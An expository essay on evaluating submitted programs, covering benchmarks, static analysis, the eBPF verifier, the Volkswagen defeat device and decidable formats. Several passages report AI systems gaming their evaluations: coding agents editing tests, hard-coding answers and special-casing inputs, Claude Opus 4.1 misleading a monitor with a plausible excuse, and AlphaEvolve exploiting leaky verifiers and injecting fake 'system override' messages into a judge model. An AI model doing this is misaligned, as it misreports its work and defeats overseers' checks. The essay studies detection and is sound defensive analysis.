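Some of the cheating under loose instructions may have been an attempt to do what the user wanted. A model told to follow the specification and pass all tests cannot do both, and it may take the tests as the better guide. The strict wording rules out that explanation, yet GPT-5 still passed more than half of the conflicting repair tasks under it. The drop to 9 percent suggests that much of the remaining cheating came from having no accepted way to report that the task was broken. An evaluator can easily provide one, and Zhong and colleagues found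 that it reduced performance on ordinary tasks only slightly, but it does not stop a submitter who wants to cheat.

Hiding the tests reduced the rate to nearly zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and blocked editing, but models could still use special cases and false comparisons. The near-zero rate for hidden tests doesn't show that the programs were correct, because models can be expected to rarely produce a wrong value they have never seen.

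Feedback had a smaller effect. Averaged over all models, letting them submit several times with reports of failed tests raised the honest pass rate on SWE-bench from 80 to 83 percent and the cheating rate on conflicting repair tasks from 33 to 38 percent.

The researchers also tested whether language models could act as monitors and catch the cheats by reading the record of each attempt. Every pass on an impossible task is a cheat, so they could count the misses exactly. On the puzzles, the monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheats. On the repair tasks, which involve many files, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50 percent and the stronger Claude Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 percent. The false alarm rate is less certain, because the monitors also flagged some passes on the original, unaltered tasks, and most of the flagged passes that the researchers sampled were real cheating.

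In one missed case, the task was to stop Django, a web framework, from using two outdated option names, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 first wrote the correct code, saw the test fail and reversed the priority, explaining that this preserved backward compatibility. The monitor accepted the explanation. The explanation is plausible in general, and a reviewer has to compare the change with the task description to see that it defeats the purpose of the repair.

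ImpossibleBench measures what models do when they cannot pass the tests honestly, so its cheating rates don't estimate how often models cheat on ordinary tasks. But other benchmarks can create the same situation by accident. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that reject correct solutions. On such a task, a model that fits its code to the tests scores better than one that follows the specification.

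### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

The models in ImpossibleBench date from 2025. METR's June 2026 evaluation of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, measures how cheating affects a score. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task disallows. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

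| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The same runs give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on how cheating is counted. Counting a cheat as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Counting it as a failure may underrate the model, which might have been able to do the task properly. Excluding cheats left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so that method's interval is very wide.

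All three figures also depend on how many cheats METR found. An undetected cheat counts as a success under every method, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence the rate of cheating, and it regards none of the figures as a robust measurement. To judge the model's abilities it relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication under a confidentiality agreement. METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions.)

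Someone who only wants to know whether to accept one program can reject it if it cheats in the test run. But detecting the cheat doesn't show what the submitter can do, because there is still no honest result.

### Scores computed from approximations

Testing sample points also causes trouble when the evaluator calculates a score instead of a verdict. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, keeps a population of programs, has a language model rewrite the better ones, and uses an evaluator to decide which results to keep. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes applying AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several, but its search also exploited weaknesses in the set-up, which the paper calls a "cheating phenomenon". One source of weakness was a "leaky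 verifier" that checked only finitely many points when a condition, such as being positive, had to hold at every point.

An evaluator that checks whether a function is positive only at multiples of 0.001 would accept (x − 0.50025)(x − 0.50075), which is positive at all of those points but negative between 0.50025 and 0.50075. A person would be unlikely to propose this function by accident, but a search can be driven toward functions like it if narrow dips improve the score.

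The clearest exploit in the paper involved integrals. For a non-negative function f with total integral 1, the integral of the product of f and a copy of f shifted by t measures how much the two overlap. The goal is to choose f so that the smallest overlap over all shifts from 0 to 1 is as large as possible, and earlier work had shown that the best possible value lies between 0.37 and 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator computed the integrals numerically, from the function's values at finitely many points. The search always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and received an impossibly high score.

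Suppose an evaluator estimates the integral of a function from 0 to 1 by averaging its values at 1,000 evenly spaced points. If the function is 1 within a millionth of each point and 0 everywhere else, the evaluator reports an integral of 1, but the true value is 0.002. The function special-cases the integration points in the same way that a table of test answers special-cases the known tests.

Georgiev and colleagues proposed a repair but did not rerun the problem. They would allow only bounded step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width, because that format had worked on several related problems. The restriction also closes this loophole, provided a whole number of steps fits between 0 and 1. The integral of a step function is a finite sum, so the evaluator can compute it without sampling error. As one copy slides across the other, the overlap changes linearly between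 shifts where the steps line up, so the evaluator can find the smallest overlap by checking only those shifts, and there are finitely many of them.

On other problems, the researchers kept the general approach and made the verifier more exact. For one question about where a function last changes sign, they compared what they call a leaky verifier, which was fast and used ordinary floating-point numbers, with a slower one that used exact fractions. For related bounds on how densely spheres can fill space, they had to use extended precision and exact fractions. When AlphaEvolve searched for the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size, the evaluator added up how far the spheres overlapped. Rounding makes a total of exactly zero hard to reach, so they accepted a total below about 10^−20 and used a mathematical argument to show that an exact arrangement existed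 nearby.

They took similar care with a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two turns. Standard software for intersecting shapes accumulated errors that they could not control, so they represented the solid as a cloud of points, moved it in very small steps and checked rigorously which parts stayed inside the corridor the whole way. This guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81, slightly less than their estimate of 1.84. An evaluator that reports the guaranteed figure is slightly less accurate, but the search can't raise its score by exploiting errors in the estimate.

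Exact scoring does not help if the evaluator tests the wrong inputs. In a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the task is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an n × n grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The researchers told AlphaEvolve to find a method for all n but scored it only on perfect squares, which make up 45 of the first 2,025 values of n. It found optimal tilings for all perfect squares, but one program that did so performed inconsistently on other values. This was not cheating, because the program did what it was scored on.

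Two further experiments used inexpensive language models as part of the evaluator. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden function and could put simple questions to a model that had been given it. The model had instructions never to reveal the function completely, but some phrasings led it to write out the formula, and the best programs came to specialise in getting such replies quickly. The researchers stopped the leak by allowing only "yes" or "no" and treating anything else as "yes", but the model often answered difficult questions wrongly, which made the scores noisy.

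The other experiment was a logic puzzle with three doors and three guards, played by language models. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies and one is truthful only about a particular door. Within minutes AlphaEvolve found a strategy that guarantees the top prize of $110, but it averaged only $83 because the models could not follow its convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. Because the evaluator still undervalued a correct solution, cheating was the best way to improve the score. AlphaEvolve then produced messages that claimed a system override and ordered the guard to tell the truth, and these earned the full $110.

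Even better evaluators leave some inputs untested. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also used AlphaEvolve, states that the system does not replace the mathematical step from a finite test set to a general statement. Georgiev and colleagues took that step for a construction in three-dimensional geometry over finite number systems. AlphaEvolve found a construction that scored well on many large primes, another AI system proved that it works for every prime of the relevant kind, and a third put the proof into a computer-checkable form. They could do this only because the proof was fairly elementary. They had to check the argument for the four-dimensional version by hand.

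A more exact calculation also does not ensure that the evaluator scores the right thing. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes an algebraic geometry project that used AlphaEvolve to search for a quantity that decreases as a procedure simplifies a singular point. The researchers spent less time tuning the model than revising the evaluator until a high score corresponded to their mathematical goal.

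## What static analysis can and cannot catch

Unlike a test, which shows what a program does on one input, a static analyser can draw conclusions about every input at once because it works with descriptions of whole sets of values. The standard theory for doing this soundly is *abstract interpretation*, which Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. At each point in the program, the analyser keeps a simple description that covers every value a variable could have there. The description may also cover values that never occur, which cause false alarms.

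### Following a short program with intervals

One simple description of a number is an interval, which gives a smallest and a largest possible value. Take this program, where n can be any whole number:

```
read n
if n > 10:  step = 3
otherwise:  step = 1
i = 0
while i < 100:
    i = i + step
return i
```

The program returns 102 when n is above 10 and 100 otherwise. The analyser has to determine as much of this as it can without choosing a value for n.

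Since n could be anything, the analyser follows both branches of the "if". One leaves step in the interval [3, 3] and the other in [1, 1]. Where the branches meet, the analyser must use a single interval that covers both, so it records step as [1, 3].

At the loop, it tracks the values that i can have each time the program tests whether i is below 100:

| Stage of the analysis | Interval for i at the loop test |
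|---|---|
| First arrival | [0, 0] |
| After one trip round the loop | [0, 3] |
| After two trips | [0, 6] |
| After widening | [0, ∞) |
| After recomputing the loop once more | [0, 102] |

The upper end grows by 3 on each trip. In this loop it would settle at 102 after 34 trips, but in a loop without a limit it would grow forever, and the analysis would never finish. The analyser therefore *widens* the interval by setting the upper end to infinity. The new interval covers every possible value but is very loose. To tighten it, the analyser goes through the loop once more. Only values up to 99 pass the test, and adding between 1 and 3 to them gives at most 102. The loop ends when i is at least 100, so the analyser reports that the final value of i lies in [100, 102].

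This proves that the program never returns more than 102. If the next line used the result to look up an entry in a table numbered from 0 to 102, the lookup would stay inside the table for every n, and no number of test runs could establish that.

The program also never returns 101, but the analyser cannot prove it, because 101 lies in [100, 102]. If the next line divided by i − 101, the analyser would warn of a division by zero that can't happen. This is a *false alarm*, and a gatekeeper that acted on it would wrongly reject the program. The interval [1, 3] does not record that step is never 2 or that it stays the same throughout the loop. A program that added 1 on some iterations and 3 on others could reach 101.

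A shorter program computes the same function:

```
read n
if n > 10:  return 102
otherwise:  return 100
```

Suppose a gatekeeper rejects any program with a return statement whose interval contains 101. It accepts this version, where the intervals are [102, 102] and [100, 100], and rejects the version with the loop. Rice's theorem rules out only a perfect checker, which would have to give both programs the same verdict, but a sound analyser's verdict may depend on how the program is written. An honest author whose program is falsely rejected can rewrite it until the analyser can verify it.

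### Checking an assertion and finding one

The analyser had to find the bound of 102 by itself. If the submitter had claimed that i always lies between 0 and 102 at the loop test, the analyser could have checked the claim in one pass, without widening. The starting value 0 is in the range, and a value in the range that passes the test is at most 99, so the next value is at most 102.

*Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2018) formally defines analysers and verifiers. An analyser reads a program and returns an assertion about it from a fixed set, such as the set of all intervals. A verifier reads a program together with an assertion and answers "true" or "don't know". Both must always finish. The paper proves a version of Rice's theorem for semantic properties. No sound analyser can always return the strongest true assertion unless every assertion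 in the set holds for all programs or for none. Under mild conditions on the verifier, no sound verifier can confirm every true assertion either, with the same exception.

One can use any analyser as a verifier by running it and checking whether its result implies the assertion in question. One can also easily use a verifier as an analyser when the set of assertions is finite, by trying them all and returning the strongest that the verifier confirms, provided a strongest one exists. For a program that sets x to 0, a verifier might confirm both "x is at most 0" and "x is at least 0". Neither implies the other, so if the set does not include "x is 0", there may be no strongest assertion to return.

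A verifier cannot always be converted into an equally powerful analyser when there are infinitely many assertions. Cousot and colleagues' example has one assertion for each number n, "the program halts on input 0 within n steps", and one more that is true of every program. A verifier can check each step limit by running the program for n steps. An equally powerful analyser would have to return the exact number of steps if the program halts and the always-true assertion if it doesn't, which would solve the halting problem. Their theorem is worded as if it covered every infinite set of assertions, but the proof uses only this one. It therefore shows that no general method turns verifiers into analysers, although the conversion is easy for some infinite sets.

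An evaluator with a fixed specification has the easier task in principle because it only has to check one assertion. In practice, it also needs intermediate assertions, such as the range of i in the loop, and someone has to find them.

### The gatekeeper in the Linux kernel

Linux uses an analyser of this kind to decide which programs it will run in its kernel, the core of the operating system. eBPF lets users load small programs into the kernel to customise networking, monitoring and security. A mistake in one of these programs can crash or hang the whole machine, so the *eBPF verifier* analyses each program first and refuses any it cannot show to be safe. Among other things, a safe program must halt and stay within the memory it is allowed to use.

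The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page says the verifier tracks each register (a slot that holds one value) and each place on the program's stack. It records whether the program has written there and whether the content is a number or a pointer to a particular kind of memory. It rejects programs that read a register before writing to it. For numbers, the verifier keeps the smallest and largest possible values and updates them at branches. After the test "greater than 8", the minimum is 9 on the branch where the test passes, and the maximum is 8 on the other.

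*Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) lists five descriptions that the verifier keeps of each number. Four are intervals, for the full 64 bits and the lower 32 bits, each read as signed and as unsigned. The fifth is a pattern in which every bit is 0, 1 or unknown. The pattern 01x0 stands for the numbers 4 and 6. If the interval for the same register is [2, 6], the verifier can use the pattern to tighten it to [4, 6].

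The verifier also follows each path through a program separately unless it can rule that path out. An analyser that did this for the loop program would avoid the false alarm about 101, because step would be exactly 3 on one path and exactly 1 on the other. But it would have to go round the loop 34 times on the first path and 100 times on the second. Each two-way branch can also double the number of paths, so twenty in a row can produce more than a million. In an example from the Linux Plumbers Conference's *State Pruning* (2025), a single conditional jump in a six-instruction program raises the number of instructions to simulate to nine.

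To limit its work, the verifier stops following a path when it reaches an instruction in a state that an earlier, accepted state already covers. It also rejects any program that would make it examine more than a set limit of instructions in total. The kernel documentation describes a first pass that rejects all loops. *Keel* (2026), a paper on checking proofs inside the kernel, states the requirement as bounded control flow and termination on all inputs, which allows loops that the verifier can prove will end.

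These limits are unrelated to whether a program is safe, and honest programmers do a good deal of work to get around them. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes 72 changes, found in the histories of popular eBPF projects, that programmers made to get safe programs past the verifier. The most common fix, used in 27 cases, was to split or simplify the program. BMC, which speeds up a widely used caching system, needed two programs by design, but its developers had to write seven. The study looked only at changes related to verifier problems, so it doesn't show what share of safe programs the verifier rejects.

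In another 22 cases, programmers changed the source code so that the compiler would translate it into instructions the verifier could follow. One program from the networking project Cilium read a memory address from a field that the source code declares as a 32-bit number. The compiler copied the address with a 32-bit instruction, so the verifier treated it as an ordinary number and rejected the program for using it as an address. The verifier accepted the program after the programmers wrote that step by hand in low-level code. Jia and colleagues add that many eBPF programs pass only if the compiler runs at one particular optimisation setting, so the verifier may accept or reject the same source code depending on which instructions the compiler chooses.

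Program authors also get little help finding the cause of a rejection. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) points out that the error message marks where verification stopped, which can be far from where the program lost the information the verifier needed.

Some of the false rejections come from errors in the verifier. Vishwanathan and colleagues trace one group of them to branches that can never run. Suppose a register holds exactly 15. The verifier's bit pattern records this, but its interval is the looser [0, 15]. At the test "at most 10", an older version of the verifier checked only the interval, treated the branch as possible and cut the interval to [0, 10]. Combining this with the bit pattern then raised the lower end to 15, giving the impossible interval [15, 10]. This contradiction proves that the branch never runs, but the verifier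 reset the register to "any value" and kept checking the branch, so harmless code that never runs could look dangerous.

Such contradictions led to bug reports and patches for more than three years. In one incident, the verifier rejected valid Cilium programs when a machine restarted, and an entire cluster lost its network connections. An earlier formal proof that the verifier's operations are sound had missed the problem because it covered only values that can occur when the program runs, and no values can occur on an impossible branch. Vishwanathan and colleagues' repair checks whether any number fits all five descriptions and drops the branch if none does. It slowed verification by an average of 1.48 percent, and the kernel's developers have adopted its central operation.

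Accepting an unsafe program is a worse mistake than rejecting a safe one. Researchers have looked for such errors in the eBPF verifier by using formal proofs and by comparing its conclusions with real runs. Every additional component that the kernel has to trust increases the risk. For example, *Keel* reports 13 previously unknown bugs in a kernel component that checks proofs supplied with eBPF programs, and some of them could let unsafe programs in.

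It is also unclear how well the verifier's record predicts its performance against hostile submitters. Vishwanathan and colleagues describe the verifier as the component that lets untrusted code run safely in the kernel. But Jia and colleagues write that eBPF's safety model is meant to catch programming mistakes, not attacks, and that in practice only trusted users with full control of the machine install eBPF programs.

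Even a flawless verifier would not help the prime contest much, because it checks only that a program is safe to run. The entry with one planted error is safe, since it reads no forbidden memory and it halts. A network filter that secretly lets one attacker's messages through could pass for the same reason.

### Rules aimed at special cases

An evaluator could look for special cases directly. Banning tables of constants would reject the fast version of Miller-Rabin, and banning comparisons of the input with constants would reject nearly every primality test, because they handle 0, 1 and 2 separately. Banning only large constants does little, since a program can compute a large number from small ones. For example, the dishonest entry could multiply the three factors of its composite number.

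Abstract interpretation works better here than searching for suspicious text. If the program multiplies the three factors, the analyser multiplies them too and gets an interval that contains only their product. Inside the branch "if n equals this number", the interval for n also shrinks to that number. The analyser can then report that the program treats a single input differently, even if the constant is not written out in the code. It can't determine whether the answer is wrong, because intervals do not express primality, but the judge can run the entry on that input and compare the answer with the Baillie-PSW test. A submitter who expects this can hide the exact value from the analyser, for example by computing it in a loop where widening discards the detail.

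Another approach is to compare a submission's text with trusted text. In the Darwin Game, a 2020 LessWrong tournament, pairs of programs repeatedly chose numbers from 0 to 5, and each scored its own number only if the two added up to at most 5. Programs could read their opponent's source code. Several players formed an alliance whose programs combined a shared block of code with a part each member wrote independently. The shared block compared its own text with the corresponding block in the opponent's source and cooperated if they matched. One member submitted a program that passed the comparison but did not behave like the others.

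The check failed because it compared only part of each program. Identical blocks of code can behave differently in different programs, because what a block does can depend on the code around it. Comparing the complete programs and running them in identical environments would have closed this gap, but it would also have forced all members to submit the same program. A judge that accepts only one published primality test has the same problem.

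### Test-recognising code in car engines

Static analysis can be very effective when investigators know what kind of special case to look for. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating in emissions tests. Regulators test a car on a fixture that lets its wheels turn in place while it follows a published schedule of speeds. The test was therefore a point-sampling evaluator whose sample points the manufacturer knew. Volkswagen's engine software recognised the schedule and switched off some emission controls when the car was not being tested, producing up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

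Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, first worked out by hand how the software recognised a test. The software stored pairs of curves giving upper and lower limits on the distance a car should have covered at each moment after the engine starts. As long as the actual distance stayed between the two curves, the software assumed a test was under way.

They then built a tool, CurveDiff, to find this pattern in other versions of the engine software. The tool translates the machine code into a form in which every value has exactly one origin, so it can trace where each value comes from and goes. It collects all calls to a standard function that reads a point off a stored curve, and looks for two calls that take the same time value as input, use different curves, and feed their results into a range check on the same quantity. Finally, it extracts the curves, converts the speeds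 in the official test schedules into distances, and compares the two.

The tool took less than two minutes to analyze a typical piece of software. It finished analyzing 924 software images (the paper's introduction gives 926) and flagged 406 of them, or 44 percent, as containing a potential defeat device. "Defeat device" is the legal term for software or equipment that weakens emission controls in normal driving. In 333 of the 406, at least one pair of curves was active. The others contained the check, but with settings that no drive could satisfy. For exhaust gas recirculation, one of the affected systems, Contag and colleagues also confirmed automatically in 247 images that the check changed how the engine ran.

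This success was possible because the researchers had manufacturer documents that car enthusiasts had passed around, the test schedules were public, and the same supplier had written the software for all the cars, using the same curve function throughout. The developers had also made little effort to hide the check from code analysis. A match with an official test schedule is strong evidence, because there is hardly any innocent reason for engine software to store one.

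A clean result from CurveDiff is much weaker evidence than a detection, because the tool examines each function in isolation and may miss a check spread over several. It also looks only for curves and was not designed to find a simple timer. Contag and colleagues found such a timer by hand in the software of a Fiat 500X, where one of two routines for cleaning a catalyst could start only in the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, about as long as a standard test.

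Finding a special case also doesn't settle whether it is legitimate. The US rules allow exceptions for starting the engine, for emergency vehicles and for preventing accidents, so legitimate engine software may contain special cases too. In Domke and Burger's *10 years of Dieselgate*, one of Contag's co-authors describes examining the software of dozens of engine controllers. More often than not, a court ruled that the suspicious logic he found was a defeat device, but that took a legal judgment as well as a technical one.

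### Language models as reviewers

A language model can review code without a list of patterns to search for. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared model reviewers with two simpler ways of catching cheats. Coding agents received 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. Each agent worked in a folder containing the problem, most of the tests and the script that ran them, and could read and change all of these files. The researchers held back 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

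Nine of the problems were ambiguous because their tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. On the other 145, outright cheating was rare. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded test answers on one problem, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so on three. On the nine ambiguous problems, Codex hard-coded answers four times and Claude Code three times.

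Held-out tests gave useful but imperfect warnings. Fourteen programs from the three agents in the comparison (the third was Google's Gemini CLI) passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Ten of these were cheats or partial solutions that worked only for some inputs. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude's partial solutions also passed every hidden test, because the problem's tests were poorly spread. A partial solution might always return 0 for large inputs because 0 is usually right, like an entry in the prime contest that outputs "composite" whenever it is unsure.

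Checking for edited test files was less informative, because only Gemini changed or deleted any, and its programs were correct in all of those cases. It had apparently learned to clean up files after finishing.

The model reviewers read the problem and the finished program, and classified it as a cheat, a partial solution or an honest attempt. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed none of the known cheats, and two older models made no errors. Across all problems, GPT-5 missed two of the 12 known cheats, both on a problem with a faulty test. GPT-5 did not see the tests, so a program written to match the faulty one may have looked like an honest mistake.

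The reviewers judged programs from two agents, which had hard-coded answers on only four unambiguous problems, so a perfect record there is weak evidence. People checked the programs that at least one method had flagged, plus a sample of the rest, and the researchers assumed that the remaining programs were honest. A cheat that fooled every method would not count as a miss unless it was in the sample. The measured rate of cheating also depends heavily on the definition. GPT-5 classified 4.5 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's programs as cheats, or 25.3 percent if partial solutions count too.

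Gabor and colleagues expect reviewing to be harder in large projects, and ImpossibleBench's monitors missed far more cheats in repairs to real software than in short puzzles. Gabor and colleagues also note that model reviewers are more exposed than held-out tests to *prompt injection*, where a submission includes text meant to influence the model reading it. The agents in their study were not instructed to hide anything from a reviewer. A submitter who wants to hide a special case can do more than write misleading comments. If the inputs are too long for anyone to try them all, standard cryptographic assumptions imply that a program can contain a special case whose triggering input no efficient analysis of the code can find.

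## Restricted formats in which the question can be decided

An evaluator can accept only entries in a *restricted format*, such as a small language. A restricted format is a proper subset of all programs whose members a machine can recognise. Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, so a perfect judge may exist for a restricted format. However, honest entries outside the format are rejected too, and most, but not all, of the formats below make some functions impossible to submit.

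### Why halting is not enough

Requiring submissions to be written in a language in which every program halts does not by itself make the question decidable. The most common mistake about restricted formats is to assume that it does, because the proof of Rice's theorem uses programs that may hang.

The usual example of such a language is LOOP, which *Tight Polynomial Worst-Case Bounds for Loop Programs* (2019) credits to Meyer and Ritchie. Its variables hold whole numbers of any size. A program can set a variable to 0, copy one variable to another, add 1, or repeat a block x times. The value of x when the loop starts fixes the number of repetitions, so a LOOP program always halts. LOOP programs compute exactly the *primitive recursive* functions, which include nearly everything people compute in practice.

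For any program M and input i, let h(t) be 1 if M halts on i within t steps and 0 otherwise. A LOOP program can compute h by storing the state of M in its variables and simulating one step of M in a loop that runs t times. Since h is always 0 exactly when M never halts on i, an algorithm that could tell whether a LOOP program always returns 0 would solve the halting problem.

The same construction defeats a judge in a prime contest without an upper limit:

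```
entry(n):
    run M on input i for n steps
    if M has halted:  answer "composite"
    otherwise:        answer whether n is prime, by trial division
```

This entry halts on every n and can be written in LOOP. It is correct if M never halts, but if M halts at step s, it is wrong on every prime from s upward. No judge can always determine whether such an entry is correct.

Restricting entries to LOOP programs makes a few more properties decidable. By the Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield–Tseitin theorem, a judge that must handle all total programs can decide nothing by reading the source that it could not decide from test runs. The proof needs a program that can search for another program and then run whichever one it finds. No single LOOP program can run every other LOOP program, so the proof fails for this format. In *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, Hoyrup (2018) worked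 out exactly which properties become decidable. His result covers any class of total functions whose programs a machine can list, including the primitive recursive functions and the functions computable in polynomial time.

The programs of such a class can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The complexity of a finite list of outputs is the number of the first program whose outputs begin with that list. A machine can compute it by trying the programs in order, because they all halt. A judge can therefore decide whether a program has the property "for every n, the first n outputs have complexity at most n". For program 1,000, the judge has to check only the values of n below 1,000, because program 1,000 itself produces the outputs, so their complexity is never more than 1,000. Test runs alone can't decide the property, because after any number of good outputs, the next one may result in a list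 that no low-numbered program produces.

The property may replace "at most n" with any computable bound that never decreases and grows without limit. Hoyrup proved that every semi-decidable property can be built from such bounds and conditions on finitely many outputs. An algorithm lists pairs, each with a finite list of outputs and a bound, and a function has the property if it satisfies at least one pair. A property is decidable if both it and its negation have this form.

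This helps an evaluator very little. The new properties concern how simple the beginnings of a function's output are, and the source provides only an upper bound on the program's number, much as in Hoyrup and Rojas's theorem about total programs. Whether a function is always 0 remains undecidable, so a format in which correctness is decidable has to be much narrower than LOOP.

### Tables and automata

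The narrowest format is a finite table of inputs and outputs. The judge compares each row with the specification, so a special case shows up as a wrong row. But for the prime contest below 2^64, a table with one bit per number would fill 2.3 billion gigabytes, and no finite table can cover a task with unlimited inputs.

A *finite automaton* handles inputs of any length with a fixed number of states. It reads the input one symbol at a time, moves to a new state that depends only on the current state and the symbol, and outputs yes or no depending on the state it ends in. For example, an automaton with three states can recognise multiples of 3 in binary. Its state is the remainder r when the number read so far is divided by 3. Reading a digit b changes the state to the remainder when 2r + b is divided by 3, and the automaton outputs yes if it ends in state 0.

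Suppose a submitter sends a different automaton for this task, with six states that track the remainder on division by 6 and answer yes at 0 and 3. To compare the two, the judge runs them side by side and records every pair of states that they can reach together:

| Pair of states (mod 3, mod 6) | After reading 0 | After reading 1 | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | yes, yes |
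| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 3) | no, no |
| (2, 2) | (1, 4) | (2, 5) | no, no |
| (0, 3) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | yes, yes |
| (1, 4) | (2, 2) | (0, 3) | no, no |
| (2, 5) | (1, 4) | (2, 5) | no, no |

No further pairs appear, and the answers match in all six. The automata therefore agree on every binary number, however long.

Suppose the submitter now plants an error, so that the automaton reports 3,825,123,056,546,413,051 as a multiple of 3. This number has 62 binary digits, and to recognise it the automaton needs states that track how many of those digits the input has matched. One such automaton has 66 states. Random tests would almost certainly miss the error, but the side-by-side search visits at most 66 pairs before it reaches one with different answers, and the digits along the path to that pair are those of the planted number. In general, the search visits at most m × n pairs, where m and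 n are the numbers of states in the two automata.

Finite automata cannot count arbitrarily high, so they cannot check whether the brackets in a formula match. An automaton with k states must reach the same state after two different numbers of opening brackets between 0 and k. If the same closing brackets follow, it accepts both inputs or rejects both, although they need different numbers of closing brackets.

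### Addition without multiplication

*Presburger arithmetic* consists of statements about whole numbers that use addition, order, "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that an algorithm can decide whether any such statement is true. The previous section's short program, which returns 102 if n is above 10 and 100 otherwise, becomes the formula "(n > 10 and r = 102) or (n ≤ 10 and r = 100)". To compare it with a specification in the same language, a judge checks whether any n and r satisfy one formula but not the other. This check finds a program that departs from the specification even for a single n.

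Automata can decide these statements. The numbers are written in binary, one below the other, and the automaton reads one column of digits at a time, starting with the units. To check x + y = z, it only has to store the carry. Automata for two formulas can be combined into one for "and" or "or", and "there is a y" becomes an automaton that guesses the digits of y. Converting a guessing automaton back into an ordinary one can increase the number of states exponentially. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. Fischer and Rabin showed in 1974 that every decision procedure needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statements of length n, for a fixed positive constant c. If the formulas contain no "for every" or "there is", finding a number on which two of them disagree is NP-complete, but solvers can often do it in practice.

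Presburger arithmetic allows multiplying a variable by a fixed number, since 3x is x + x + x, but not multiplying two variables. It therefore cannot express the usual definition of a composite number, a × b with both factors above 1. No other definition works, because any set of numbers that a Presburger formula describes eventually repeats with a fixed period, and the primes do not. If the language allowed multiplying variables, it could express the polynomial equations from the discussion of Rice's theorem, and no algorithm could decide all its statements.

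LOOP programs show how close this limit is to ordinary programming. In a LOOP program without nested loops, a loop's body can only clear variables, copy them and add fixed amounts. After t repetitions, each variable holds a constant or one of the starting values, plus a fixed multiple of t, with corrections that depend only on whether t is small and on its remainder when divided by some fixed number. For example, repeating "add 1 to y" x times produces y + x, and swapping two variables x times shows whether x is odd. Presburger formulas can describe all of this, so equivalence of two such programs is decidable. Deciding whether they differ on some input is again NP-complete.

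One loop inside another is enough to multiply:

```
repeat x times:
    repeat y times:
        add 1 to z
```

This adds x × y to z. With multiplication, a program can evaluate both sides of a polynomial equation and return 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The equation has no solution in natural numbers exactly when this program is equivalent to one that always returns 0. No algorithm can decide whether every such equation has a solution, so equivalence is undecidable from the first level of nesting.

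Some questions about nested loops become decidable if the judge gives up precision. *Tight Polynomial Worst-Case Bounds for Loop Programs* describes work on a weakened LOOP language in which loops may stop early and a nondeterministic choice replaces each "if". In that language, an algorithm can decide whether values grow at most polynomially. This helps in evaluating running time, but it doesn't show whether a program's answers are right.

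### Polynomials, where random tests work

For formulas built only from addition and multiplication, a few random tests are almost as good as a proof. Suppose a contest asks for a fast formula for the determinant of a 100 × 100 matrix, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime q, which means keeping only the remainder on division by q. These remainders form a *field*, in which one can divide by anything except 0. The determinant is a polynomial of degree 100 in 10,000 variables.

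By the *Schwartz–Zippel lemma*, two different polynomials of degree at most d over a field of q elements agree on at most a fraction d/q of all points. With one variable, this holds because their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, which has at most d roots. With two variables x and y, let x^k be the highest power of x in the difference. Its coefficient is a polynomial in y of degree at most d − k, so a random y makes it zero with probability at most (d − k)/q. If the coefficient is not zero, the difference is a polynomial of degree k in x, and a random x is a root with probability at most k/q. These two bounds add up to d/q, and the argument extends to more variables one at a time.

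Let q be the prime 2^61 − 1, about 2.3 × 10^18. The judge draws a random matrix modulo q, computes its determinant by a trusted method and compares the result with the submission's output. A wrong submission of degree at most 100 passes with probability below 5 in 10^17. Testing on two independent random matrices reduces this to below 3 in 10^33.

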